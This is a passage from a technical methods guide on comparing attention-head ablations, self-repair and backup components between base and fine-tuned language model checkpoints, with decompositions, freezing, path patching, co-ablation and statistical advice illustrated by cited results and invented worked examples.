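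To match the dose, one inserts *v* = *m* − dose × *D*/2, using each checkpoint's own activations. A whole head's output is a vector, so one can move it a fraction (1 − dose)/2 of the way towards its output on the partner prompt. A *dose curve* repeats this at several doses, such as +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, to show whether the checkpoints differ throughout the normal range or only at the strongest intervention.

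Interventions with a matched dose can still differ in other ways. In the example, zero ablation lowers the neuron's activation by 4 in both checkpoints, but fine-tuning has changed the later component's response per unit of activation from 0.33 to 0.50. If it had stayed at 0.33, zero ablation would give a response of 1.33 in both checkpoints, and a dose of 0 would give 1.00 and 0.67.

Whether to match the dose or the change in activation therefore depends on the question. Matching the dose compares how the checkpoints respond to losing the same fraction of the task signal, while matching the change in activation compares how they respond to a change of the same absolute size. One dose curve can answer both questions if the researcher also records the activation change at each dose, which is (1 − dose) × *D*/2. Tasks without a natural opposite prompt have no dose in this sense, so the change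 in activation is the best available measure for them.

### Logits, shares and probabilities

Fine-tuning often enlarges the margin, and whether an ablation effect then appears to grow or shrink can depend on the outcome scale. In the following example, the clean margin (the margin without ablation) rises from 2 to 8. In each checkpoint, the ablation directly removes half of the clean margin, and later components restore part of what was removed. The probabilities assume that the model chooses only between the two answers.

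| Measure | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Clean margin | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Direct effect removed | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Amount restored | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Fall in margin | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Fall as a share of the clean margin | 30% | 38% |
| Fall in probability of the correct answer | 7.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Restored, as a share of the clean margin | 20% | 13% |
| Restored, as a share of the direct effect removed | 40% | 25% |
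| Restored, as a share of the erased margin | 67% | 33% |

After fine-tuning, the ablation causes a drop five times as large in logits but less than a tenth as large in probability. The fine-tuned checkpoint's probability is so high before the ablation that it stays above 99% even after a loss of 3 logits. The compensation grows from 0.4 to 1.0 logits but falls on every relative scale.

Changes in raw logits show how much an ablation affects the output, but they grow when fine-tuning strengthens all the model's preferences. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), replacing the residual stream at a matched layer changed the logits more in instruction-tuned models than in base models. In the last layer used for steering, the relevant directions were also 1.5 to 1.9 times as closely aligned with the target token's output direction after tuning. Larger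 raw effects could therefore reflect a stronger connection to the output rather than a greater role for the ablated component.

**The share of the clean margin** doesn't change when all the logits grow by the same factor, but it does depend on components unrelated to the ablation. Suppose a head adds 2 to a margin of 4, and fine-tuning strengthens other heads until the margin is 8. The head's share falls from 50% to 25%, although the head and the compensation for it haven't changed. The share is also unstable when the clean margin is close to zero, which is more common in the base checkpoint.

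**The share of the erased margin**, which Ahmad and colleagues use, divides by the loss that remains after compensation, so it exaggerates differences when compensation is strong. It is 100% if later components restore 50% of the direct effect, and 900% if they restore 90%. Dividing by the direct effect removed gives a result that is easier to interpret, but it requires measuring that effect in each checkpoint.

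**Probability** is closest to what a user experiences, but it can barely move when a confident model changes a lot. Accuracy is even less sensitive, and would show no damage to either checkpoint in the example because neither changes its answer.

Another option is to divide each effect by that of a stronger reference intervention in the same model. Chen and colleagues replaced activations from a prompt with a misleading opinion by those from the same prompt without it. They scored the result as

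(margin after replacement − margin with the opinion) / (margin without the opinion − margin with the opinion).

The score is 0 if the replacement has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original margin. Multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change the score, so uniform scaling of the logits can't explain why the early heads' effects doubled after tuning. But the score can change if the opinion moves the margin by a different amount in the two versions.

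*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a similar reference to compare different models. It divides the gain from each intervention by the gain from replacing the final token's vector, after every remaining layer, with its value from a correct prompt.

Correct measurements can still support a misleading conclusion when they are reported on only one scale, as Ahmad and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models showed. Reporting the clean margin, the raw change and at least one share for each checkpoint shows readers where the scales give different results. The shares also need error bars that include the uncertainty in the denominator, because treating it as fixed would make the result look too certain, especially in a base checkpoint with a small margin. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* includes this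 uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the prompts and recalculating both the effect and the reference gain each time.

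## Separating a head's direct effect from the downstream response

With matched prompts and a matched ablation, a researcher can split each checkpoint's ablation effect into the loss of the head's own contribution and the rest of the model's response. This takes only two runs per prompt, one with the ablation and one without.

### The decomposition by component

The steps are the same in each checkpoint:

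1. Run the prompt without ablation (the *clean run*). Record the margin, the output of every attention head and MLP layer at the final token position, and the final normalisation's scaling factor *S*.
2. Compute each component's direct effect by projecting its output onto the unembedding direction of the correct token minus that of its competitor, and dividing by *S*.
3. Ablate head A, let everything after it respond, and record the same quantities again.
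4. Recompute all the direct effects, still dividing by the clean *S*, and subtract the values from step 2.
5. Subtract the sum of these changes from the change in the margin. The remainder is what the final normalisation contributed.

The parts add up as follows:

change in margin = change in head A's direct effect + changes in later heads + changes in later MLP layers + normalisation.

The last three terms together make up the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda used this formula to split the self-repair of single heads among attention, MLPs and normalisation.

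The normalisation term can also be calculated separately, as a check on the remainder. Let *c* be the ablated run's margin computed with the clean factor *S*, and let *S*′ be the ablated run's own factor. The actual margin is *c* × *S*/*S*′, so normalisation contributes *c* × (*S*/*S*′ − 1). If this disagrees with the remainder, the code has probably missed a component or mishandled a bias term. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measured the parts in GPT-2 XL, and their sum matched the total repair to within 0.004 logits.

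The architecture determines which components can respond. In most models, an MLP reads the output of the attention heads in its own layer, so it can respond when one of them is ablated. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only components in later layers can respond. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the residual stream, so the rescaled vector is the one to record.

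The table shows the steps applied to a head whose ablation reduces performance by 1.5 in the base checkpoint and by 0.6 in the fine-tuned one. The numbers are invented.

| | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Clean margin | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| Change in head A's direct effect | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Change in later heads | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| Change in later MLP layers | +0.10 | +0.55 |
| Margin at the clean scale, *c* | 3.40 | 7.05 |
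| Ratio *S*/*S*′ | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Normalisation | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Margin after ablation | 3.50 | 7.40 |
| Self-repair | 0.50 | 1.40 |

Head A's direct effect is the same in both checkpoints, so all of the 0.90 difference comes from the downstream response. MLP layers account for 0.45 of it, normalisation for 0.25 and attention heads for 0.20. Part of normalisation's share comes only from the larger margin. Even with the base checkpoint's ratio of 1.03, normalisation would have restored 0.21 in the fine-tuned checkpoint.

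The sources of self-repair can differ greatly between models even when the totals look similar. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B both restored more than the 0.80 logits that the ablation removed. In the 410M model, 0.58 came from heads that suppressed the answer less, 0.17 from other attention heads and 0.12 from normalisation. In the 1B model, the suppressing heads restored nothing and other attention heads restored 1.11. If fine-tuning caused a shift like this, comparing only the totals would miss it.

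A head's direct effect can change even when its output doesn't. If fine-tuning makes other components write larger vectors and *S* grows by 25%, the head's direct effect falls by 20%. Recording the projection before dividing by *S* shows whether the head or the scale changed. Fine-tuning may also alter the unembedding, which one can test by projecting both checkpoints' outputs onto the base checkpoint's unembedding directions.

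### What freezing isolates

*Freezing* a component means holding its output at the clean-run value while another component is ablated. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect as the change in the model's output when one component changes and all others are frozen. Freezing a different set of components isolates a different part of the response.

| Held at clean values | Free to respond | What the fall in the margin measures |
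|---|---|---|
| All later components and the final scaling factor | Nothing | The loss of direct effect |
| All later components | Final normalisation | The same loss, minus what normalisation restores |
| Final scaling factor | All later components | The same loss, minus what later components restore |
| Selected components | Everything else | The ablation effect without those components' response |
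| Nothing | Everything | The ordinary ablation effect |

With everything else held fixed, the margin is linear in the head's output, so the run should reproduce the change in direct effect from step 4, which makes it a useful test of the code.

The normalisation estimate depends slightly on whether other components can respond. If later components were held fixed in the fine-tuned checkpoint above, the margin at the clean scale would be 6.00, and the same ratio of 1.05 would add 0.30 instead of 0.35. A comparison should therefore hold later components fixed in both checkpoints or let them respond in both.

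Models also normalise the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP, and those earlier normalisation factors can still change when only the final one is held fixed. Gong and colleagues fixed the factors of every normalisation layer in GPT-2 small, and in one variant they also fixed the mean that LayerNorm subtracts. Before using either variant, they confirmed that inserting the recorded values into an ordinary run reproduced the logits to within 0.001.

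### Freezing the backups in GPT-2 small

After removing the three name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the documented backups at the final token position. For comparison, they did the same with other sets of eight heads. They chose one of these sets with their method, conditional co-ablation, which picks the heads whose ablation effect grows most after the name movers are removed.

| How they chose the eight heads | Documented backups included, on average | Further fall in margin |
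|---|---|---|
| The documented backups | 8 | 0.57 ± 0.09 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 ± 0.07 |
| Largest ablation effect after the removal | 1 | 0.03 ± 0.08 |
| Activity that varies with the name movers' | 3 | 1.97 ± 0.06 |
| Gradient estimate in the unablated model | 0 | 1.36 ± 0.03 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.27 ± 0.37 |

The ± values are standard deviations over four sets of prompts. The 0.90 is good evidence that the heads picked by conditional co-ablation help sustain the margin, although the random comparison is imprecise.

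A large loss from freezing a set of heads doesn't show that they are backups. The gradient-based set contains none of the documented backups, yet freezing it causes more than twice the loss of freezing all eight of them. One possible reason is that freezing a suppressing head forces it to keep lowering the correct answer's logit. Consistent with this, a set that Gong and colleagues ranked by growth in direct effect repeatedly included the negative name mover 10.7, and freezing that set caused a loss of 1.62. Losses from different sets also can't be meaningfully added, because the remaining components respond differently to each freeze.

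### When freezing and the decomposition disagree

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* made both measurements on six Pythia models. The third column below is the summed change in direct effect over all attention heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups. The last column is the additional loss from freezing the heads that made up most of the positive response.

| Pythia model | Heads frozen | Net change in direct effect | Further fall when frozen |
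|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 1B | 1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| 1.4B | 14 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

In the 1B model, the heads' direct effect grew by 1.11, but the margin fell by only 0.10 when the main responder was frozen. When the two suppressing heads were frozen as well, the margin fell by 0.82, about the amount of direct effect removed. The suppressing heads had apparently been able to take over from the main responder when only that head was frozen.

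The 2.8B model shows the opposite pattern. The net change in the margin was only 0.09, but freezing the responders lowered the margin by 0.84. With the suppressing heads also frozen, the margin fell by 1.77, about twice the 0.89 that the ablation removed directly. The components that were not frozen must therefore have lowered the margin further.

The decomposition shows what each component did in the ablated run, while freezing some components shows what would have happened if they had not responded. Both are useful for comparing checkpoints, because fine-tuning could change one result without changing the other.

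Freezing can also alter the ablation itself. In the 1.4B model, one of the targeted heads was only scaled down, so it still reacted to changes in earlier heads. Freezing the responders reduced the removed direct effect from 0.76 to 0.71. Remeasuring the removed direct effect in each frozen condition is safer. The paper also froze heads that barely respond, as a control for freezing itself.

### Path patching

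*Path patching* applies the same idea to chosen paths through the model. Replacing a component's output normally affects everything after it, but path patching lets the replacement reach only one target. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component A that affects B, which in turn affects C. Path patching can show whether A also affects C directly, which ordinary patching can't.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a version with four runs. To measure the path from head A to a later head B:

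1. Run the original prompt and store all outputs.
2. Run a second prompt and store head A's output.
3. Run the original prompt with head A's output from the second prompt, hold every other component at its original output, and record what B now computes.
4. Run the original prompt again with B set to that recorded value, let everything after B respond, and measure the margin.

The target can also be narrower than a whole head. Wang and colleagues separately patched the paths into a head's queries, keys and values, the vectors it uses to compute where to attend and what to copy. They also used the final residual stream as a target, to measure the effect on the logits that bypasses later heads.

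Versions differ in what they count as a direct effect. Wang and colleagues removed the influence of paths through intermediate attention heads but still let effects pass through MLPs. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* held all downstream components fixed except the target. If later MLPs compensate, the first version includes their response in the "direct" effect. The second excludes it, so only the second version corresponds to the direct effect in the decomposition above.

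*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of paths. It treats each path through the network as having its own copy of the input, so that one can change the input along some paths but not others. The result is equivalent to a *path-specific effect* in causal inference.

Path patching can show what a compensating head responds to. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed the name-retrieving heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads responded, but the backup heads, which had contributed more after a full ablation, hardly changed or contributed slightly less. The backup heads must therefore respond at least partly to changes elsewhere in the model. Comparing only the path from a primary head to its backup in two checkpoints could miss a change in the backup's response.

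### Heads that act through other heads

The decomposition needs a different target for heads that don't write the answer themselves. McGrath and colleagues point out that a component can affect the logits directly only if it writes at the final token position. Anything it writes at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head. Even at the final position, some heads mainly affect the input of other heads. In GPT-2 small, for example, the heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers towards "Mary" but have little direct effect on the margin. For such heads, the self-repair formula mainly reflects downstream damage and doesn't measure how well other heads replace them.

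A better target here is the name mover's attention score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before softmax turns the scores into weights. Each score is the product of a query vector, computed from the residual stream at the final position, and a key vector, computed at the name's position. Holding the keys and the normalisation before the name mover at their clean values makes the score difference linear in the residual stream at the final position, so each earlier component adds its own amount to the difference, just as later components do to the margin.

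The same steps therefore apply here. One computes how much the steering head adds to the score difference, ablates it, and records how the contributions of the components between it and the name mover change. Changes in the keys and in that normalisation make up the remainder. Using scores instead of attention weights excludes the redistribution by softmax, so one should record the weights separately to see how much that redistribution matters. Finally, one checks how a change in the name mover's attention affects the margin, since the name mover may copy more or less strongly after fine-tuning.

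### Stronger repair or less downstream use

Self-repair is a net figure that combines the gains from components that compensate with the losses from components that used the ablated head's output and now work less well. Rushing and Nanda call the losses *downstream breakage* when they outweigh the gains for a head with a positive direct effect. Smaller losses are harder to notice because they only make the repair look weaker.

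Suppose head A has a direct effect of 2.0 in both the base and fine-tuned checkpoints, and compensating components restore 1.2 in both. In the base checkpoint, other components that use head A's output contribute 0.7 less when it is ablated, so the net self-repair is 0.5 and the ablation's total effect is 1.5. Fine-tuning makes those components rely less on head A, so they contribute only 0.1 less when it is ablated. The net self-repair rises to 1.1 and the total effect falls to 0.9. The calculated self-repair more than doubles, although no component compensates more than before.

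Reporting the positive and negative changes separately helps, because adding them together would hide a change in either group. In the true-or-false task of Ahmad and colleagues, for example, among the later neurons and other directions with a measurable coupling, most offset the loss but some passed it on.

However, random variation among hundreds of components makes some changes positive and others negative even if no component responds, so a separate total of the positive changes will show apparent repair. One solution is to use half of the prompts to assign components to the two groups and the other half to measure the totals. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* did something similar, choosing the responding heads on 1,000 prompts and testing them on 2,000 new ones.

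The sign of the change also doesn't show how a component compensates. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two simplified models in which a component adds *x* to the output:

- In *erasure*, a later component cancels whatever the first one adds. It adds −*x* in the clean run and nothing after the ablation, so the output is 0 in both runs.
- In *self-repair* in the narrow sense, a later component adds nothing in the clean run and adds *x* after the ablation. The output is *x* in both runs.

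In both models, the ablation effect is zero and the formula gives a repair of *x*. The models differ in the later component's clean direct effect, which is −*x* under erasure and 0 under self-repair. A comparison should therefore include the clean direct effects of the components that respond most to the ablation.

Measuring more outputs of the same ablation doesn't fully separate self-repair from the loss of a signal that later components were using, because one component can both compensate for the ablated head and depend on its signal. Path patching from head A to each of the main later components can help. If removing head A's signal from a component's input lowers that component's contribution, the component was using the signal.

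### Frozen states and early layers

Partial freezing can put a model in a state that no prompt would produce. A frozen backup head keeps the output it had when the name movers wrote "Mary", while later components receive a residual stream that is partly missing this information. Rushing and Nanda warn that models never trained on such combinations may behave erratically. They suggest freezing the normalisation, avoiding zero ablation, or patching individual paths to limit how far the model moves from its usual activations. This is less of a concern with a full freeze, which only reproduces a calculation on stored outputs.

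A related problem is that a component's measured effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared two ways of patching a head. One inserts its output from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, and the other inserts its clean output into a corrupted run. If the rest of the model simply added its contribution to the head's, the two methods would give the same effect. The difference is the *interaction*:

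interaction = effect in the clean run − effect in the corrupted run.

Suppose the margin is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the head lowers the clean margin to 3, an effect of 1. Restoring the head on the corrupted prompt raises the margin to 2.5, an effect of 2.5. The interaction is −1.5, as one would expect if other heads can compensate for this one in the clean run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative interaction for name mover 9.9 and a positive one for head 8.6, which steers the name movers.

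The interaction was small when the two prompts were very similar. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the two methods ranked heads almost identically when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names (a rank correlation of 0.92). With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15. Closely matched prompts are therefore better for comparing checkpoints. Running the test in both directions would also show whether an apparent change in a head depends on the state of the other components.

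Direct effects are harder to interpret in early layers. One can always project an early component's output onto the unembedding, and the resulting numbers still add up correctly, but later layers may transform or erase what the component wrote. Ahmad and colleagues note that this projection becomes less reliable further from the unembedding, and suggest that this explains why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. Early heads also have little direct effect, so a small difference in that effect between checkpoints is weak evidence about the mechanism. Measuring a head's effect on an intermediate target is more informative.

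### Paired differences between checkpoints

The comparison itself should use the difference between checkpoints on each prompt. For prompt *i*, let *F*ᵢ be the frozen effect, meaning the fall in the margin with all later components and the scaling factor held. Let *R*ᵢ be the self-repair. The fall in the margin under ordinary ablation is *F*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ. Subtracting the base checkpoint's values from the fine-tuned checkpoint's values gives

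difference in ablation cost = difference in *F* − difference in *R*.

In the numerical example at the start, the difference in *F* is 0 and the difference in *R* is +0.90, so the ablation's total effect falls by 0.90. Reporting both differences shows whether the change comes from the head's direct effect or the downstream response, though this is harder to interpret when later components lose head output that they used.

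Pairing the measurements by prompt reduces the standard error because the same prompts tend to have large effects in both checkpoints. Suppose the frozen effect has a standard deviation of 1.0 across prompts in each checkpoint, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The paired difference then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.63. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is 0.045. Treating the two sets of measurements as independent would give 0.10. With resample ablation, one should average each prompt's effect over the replacement prompts before taking the difference.

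A *bootstrap interval* shows how much the result depends on the choice of prompts:

1. Draw a new sample of prompts with replacement, keeping each prompt's measurements from both checkpoints together.
2. Calculate the average differences in *F* and *R*.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* used the same prompts for every model and condition, and it resampled whole templates 2,000 times because prompts from the same template are not independent. Resampling individual prompts would probably have made its intervals too narrow. Neither resampling method measures variation between training runs. With only one fine-tuned checkpoint, the interval applies only to that checkpoint, and another run with the same data might change the compensation differently.

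Readers may also want to know the restored share, *R*/*F*, but it is unstable on single prompts when the frozen effect is close to zero. Suppose three prompts have frozen effects of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.02, and self-repair of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Their shares are 50%, 50% and 500%, which average 200%, whereas dividing the average repair by the average frozen effect gives 53%. The third prompt dominates the average of the shares even though it contributes only 0.1 of the 1.6 total repair. If the frozen effect can be positive or negative, a tiny change in it can even change the share's sign.

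Dividing the averages is more stable, provided the average frozen effect is clearly different from zero in both checkpoints. The bootstrap should recalculate both averages in every sample. If the average frozen effect is near zero in some samples, the interval for the share will be extremely wide, and the differences in *F* and *R* are better to report.

Clipping each prompt's share to between 0% and 100% also removes extreme values, but it changes what the average means. Rushing and Nanda used clipping when they estimated that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, and they point out that this figure may partly reflect how often normalisation restores more than the whole effect. Clipping could also hide a real difference between checkpoints, because the clipped average would stay the same if fine-tuning raised the restored share from 100% to 150% on many prompts.

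## Ablating a component together with its backups

Freezing a backup stops it from responding to an ablation but leaves its ordinary contribution in place. A *joint ablation* removes the primary component and its suspected backups together, which shows how much the behaviour depends on the whole group. The effect can be much larger than the sum of the separate effects. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers lowered the margin by 0.28 and ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. If the two groups were independent, ablating all eleven heads would lower the margin by about 0.58, but it fell by 1.30.

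Comparing two checkpoints requires this measurement in both, with the same heads removed. The hard part is finding the backups, since fine-tuning may change which heads act as backups.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe redundancy using logic gates, where several components send signals to one receiving component. An AND gate needs all of the signals, and an OR gate needs at least one. In an ADDER gate, each signal adds its own amount. They built a toy transformer with two heads for each gate. The table gives the receiving component's output.

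| Gate | Both heads active | One head removed | Both heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 or 1.0 | 0 |

Removing either head of the OR gate alone changes nothing, so single ablations make both heads look irrelevant. A search that permanently deletes each unnecessary connection does slightly better, because it deletes the first OR connection it tests and then has to keep the second. The order of testing therefore determines which connection appears in the circuit.

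Patching in the opposite direction solves this problem. *Noising* puts corrupted outputs into a clean run, like an ordinary ablation, and *denoising* puts clean outputs into a corrupted run. Restoring either head of the OR gate raises the output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both. It misses the heads of an AND gate, because restoring one is not enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore use both methods and classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

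They checked this classification on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing a second ADDER connection clearly added to the damage. The OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups.

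OR gates can also make two checkpoints look different when they aren't. Chen, Yang and colleagues repeated their searches with 30 random seeds. Circuits of 1,000 connections found with one noising method differed from each other by about 90 more connections than circuits found with noising and denoising combined. A base circuit and a fine-tuned circuit might therefore differ only because each search kept a different OR connection. Repeating the search within each checkpoint shows how much the circuits vary when the model stays the same.

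The classification also requires noising and denoising circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections end up in the AND group. Fixing the number of connections is safer than using the same cutoff in both checkpoints, because larger logits after fine-tuning could push more connections over the cutoff.

### Interactions between components

Real heads rarely behave like exact gates. The backups in GPT-2 small contribute some before the ablation and more after it, so they fall between an OR gate and an ADDER gate. Removing each component of a pair alone, and then both together, measures where the pair falls. Suppose a primary head P adds 2.0 to the margin, and a backup B adds 0.3 while P is present and 1.4 once P is removed.

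| Removed | Margin | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | |
| P | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| P and B | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The *interaction* is the joint fall minus the two separate falls, here 2.3 − 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.1. B's ablation effect grows by this amount when P is also ablated, from 0.3 to 1.4, and so does P's when B is also ablated, from 0.9 to 2.0. Because the interaction is symmetric, it doesn't show which of the two is the backup.

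A negative interaction means each component matters less once the other is gone, as when one head supplies information to the next. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction for all 36 pairings of a head that steers GPT-2 small's name movers with an earlier head that detects the repeated name. Every interaction was negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503.

A positive interaction usually suggests redundancy, but not always. In the same study, ablating the negative name mover 10.7 raised the margin by 1.25 in the ordinary model but by only 0.62 after steering head 8.6 was ablated. The interaction is +0.63, yet head 10.7 isn't a backup for head 8.6. It depends on head 8.6's signal, so it lowers the margin less once head 8.6 is ablated. Recording each component's effect in both conditions, not just the interaction, makes such cases visible.

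With two primary heads P and Q, the growth in B's effect is the sum of B's interaction with P, its interaction with Q, and the three-way interaction among all three heads. If B contributes only when both primaries are gone, the first two interactions are zero. Testing B with one primary at a time would then miss it, so one has to remove the primaries as a group. Gong and colleagues prove that, for a group of any size, the growth is exactly the sum of all interactions that involve the candidate and at least one removed primary.

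### Conditional co-ablation

Ablating every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 joint ablations. Gong and colleagues' method, *conditional co-ablation*, needs two for each candidate:

1. With the primary set present, ablate each candidate alone and record the change in the logits.
2. Remove the whole primary set and record the logits as a new reference.
3. With the primary set still removed, ablate each candidate and record the further change from that reference.
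4. Reduce each change to a single size, average over prompts, and subtract the size in step 1 from the size in step 3. This is the candidate's *growth score*.

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the ordinary run:

size = Σ *p*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)²,

where *v*ᵢ is the change in token *i*'s logit and *v̄* is the weighted average change. A shift that affects all logits equally has size zero, because it doesn't change the probabilities.

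Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can look irrelevant in the ordinary model, using what is effectively an OR gate. Its output is *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and *b* is the backup's activation. When *q* is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of *b*, so the backup's ablation effect and gradient are zero, like those of an irrelevant component with the same activation. When *q* is 0, the output is *b*, so ablating the backup removes the entire output.

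This proof covers only scores calculated from each component separately. Relationships between components can still reveal backups. For example, the size of a backup head's output tends to vary with that of the name movers, and the table shows that this correlation alone identifies the backups well. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance.

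| Ranking of the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect, name movers present | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate, name movers present | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect, name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two ablation effects | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two ablation effects | 0.984 |
| Correlation with the name movers' output size | 0.93 |

Removing the name movers helps identify backup heads, but subtracting each head's original effect helps more, because some heads matter whether or not the name movers are present. Even so, a ranking with a high ROC-AUC can produce a mediocre short list. Only four of the eight heads with the most growth are documented backups, as are six of the top twenty. Some of the others may be real backups that Wang and colleagues didn't list.

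Wang and colleagues found the documented backups by removing the name movers, which could favour a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore defined a second group of five heads without removing anything, using the heads' attention, weights and small direct effects. Growth reached an ROC-AUC of 0.983 on this group, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. The two groups share three heads, so this is only partly a new test.

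The ranking depends on removing the right primary set, since matched sets of unrelated heads gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40. Adding one unrelated head to the correct set lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Removing just one of the three name movers gave 0.94. Leaving out a doubtful primary head therefore seems safer than including an unrelated one.

### Further tests of the growth score

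Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding the selected heads to a circuit makes it respond to damage as the full model does. They kept only the circuit's heads, ablated the rest, and measured how much the margin changed when they also removed the name movers. *Incompleteness* is the difference between this change and the change that removing the name movers causes in the full model. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added the eight heads with the most growth. When they added eight random heads instead, it was 0.50.

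This supports the method, but low incompleteness doesn't prove that the added heads are backups. Ranking by ablation effect after the removal gave an even lower incompleteness, 0.18, though only one of its eight heads was a documented backup.

Each head's growth correlated only weakly with how much it repaired, as measured by freezing the head on new prompts. Across four kinds of primary heads and three prompt templates each, the rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Growth is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist candidates but a poor estimate of how much each one repairs.

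In eight other models tested on repeated random sequences, removing the heads with the most growth did 6.7 times as much damage on average as removing random heads. Choosing heads by a gradient ranking from the ordinary model gave a ratio of 6.9, so conditioning on the removal had no overall advantage in this test.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements give another reason to doubt lists of backups. When they removed the name movers, the ablation effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from reducing the margin by 0.36 to increasing it by 0.24. The effect changed by at most 0.02 for three of the eight documented backups (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10). Head 9.0's output can't change when the name movers are removed, because it is in the same layer as the earliest of them and reads the residual stream before they write to it.

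The growth score can miss compensation from heads that stop suppressing the answer, because it measures the size of an effect without its sign. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data, the negative name mover 10.7's contribution to the margin went from −1.25 to +0.27 when the name movers were removed. That rise of 1.52 is larger than that of any backup they report, but the head would probably get a negative growth score because the size of its effect shrank from 1.25 to 0.27. Recording the signed change in the margin as well avoids this problem.

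### Why a base-checkpoint list may be wrong after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can strengthen a minor head until it becomes a backup, or turn a backup into a primary component. Chhabra and colleagues suspect that the number of backups grows during fine-tuning. A list of backups made in the base checkpoint would omit the new ones. A joint ablation using that list would leave them intact, and they could compensate in the fine-tuned checkpoint.

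Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, give broader evidence that lists of important components become outdated. They tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B through ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning, summing the absolute changes in individual connections' ablation effects. Attention connections changed much more than MLP connections. Many important components changed even on a task where the model was already more than 85% accurate.

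These changes are not all changes in mechanism. The effect of ablating a connection also depends on how much later components compensate, so a shift in compensation would increase the total. Sampling noise may also contribute, since the rankings of attention connections also agreed less between random subsets of the same data. Whatever the cause, a list of backups chosen on the base checkpoint is unreliable if the ablation effects have changed.

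### A procedure for two checkpoints

No published study appears to have ablated primary components and their backups jointly in a base checkpoint and its fine-tuned version. Gong and colleagues' eight other models include two instruction-tuned ones, but not their base versions. Their method extends to a pair of checkpoints as follows:

1. Choose the head or heads to compare, and use the same ones in both checkpoints, with the same prompts and type of ablation.
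2. On half of the prompts, rank the candidate backups by growth separately in each checkpoint.
3. Take the top *k* candidates from each ranking and merge the two lists into one set, the union.
4. On the other half of the prompts, measure four margins in each checkpoint: with nothing removed, with the primary heads removed, with the union removed, and with both removed.
5. Calculate the cost of removing the primary heads with the union present and with it removed. The difference is the growth.
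6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with random sets of the same size as the union.

Removing the union takes the same heads out of both checkpoints, including any that act as backups in only one. Using separate prompts for ranking and measurement prevents heads that ranked highly by chance from inflating the growth.

The invented numbers below continue the example of head A, whose ablation costs 1.5 in the base checkpoint and 0.6 in the fine-tuned one.

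| | Base | Fine-tuned, compensation shift | Fine-tuned, mechanism change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Head A removed | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Union removed | 4.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Both removed | 2.7 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Cost of removing A, union present | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cost of removing A, union removed | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Growth | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

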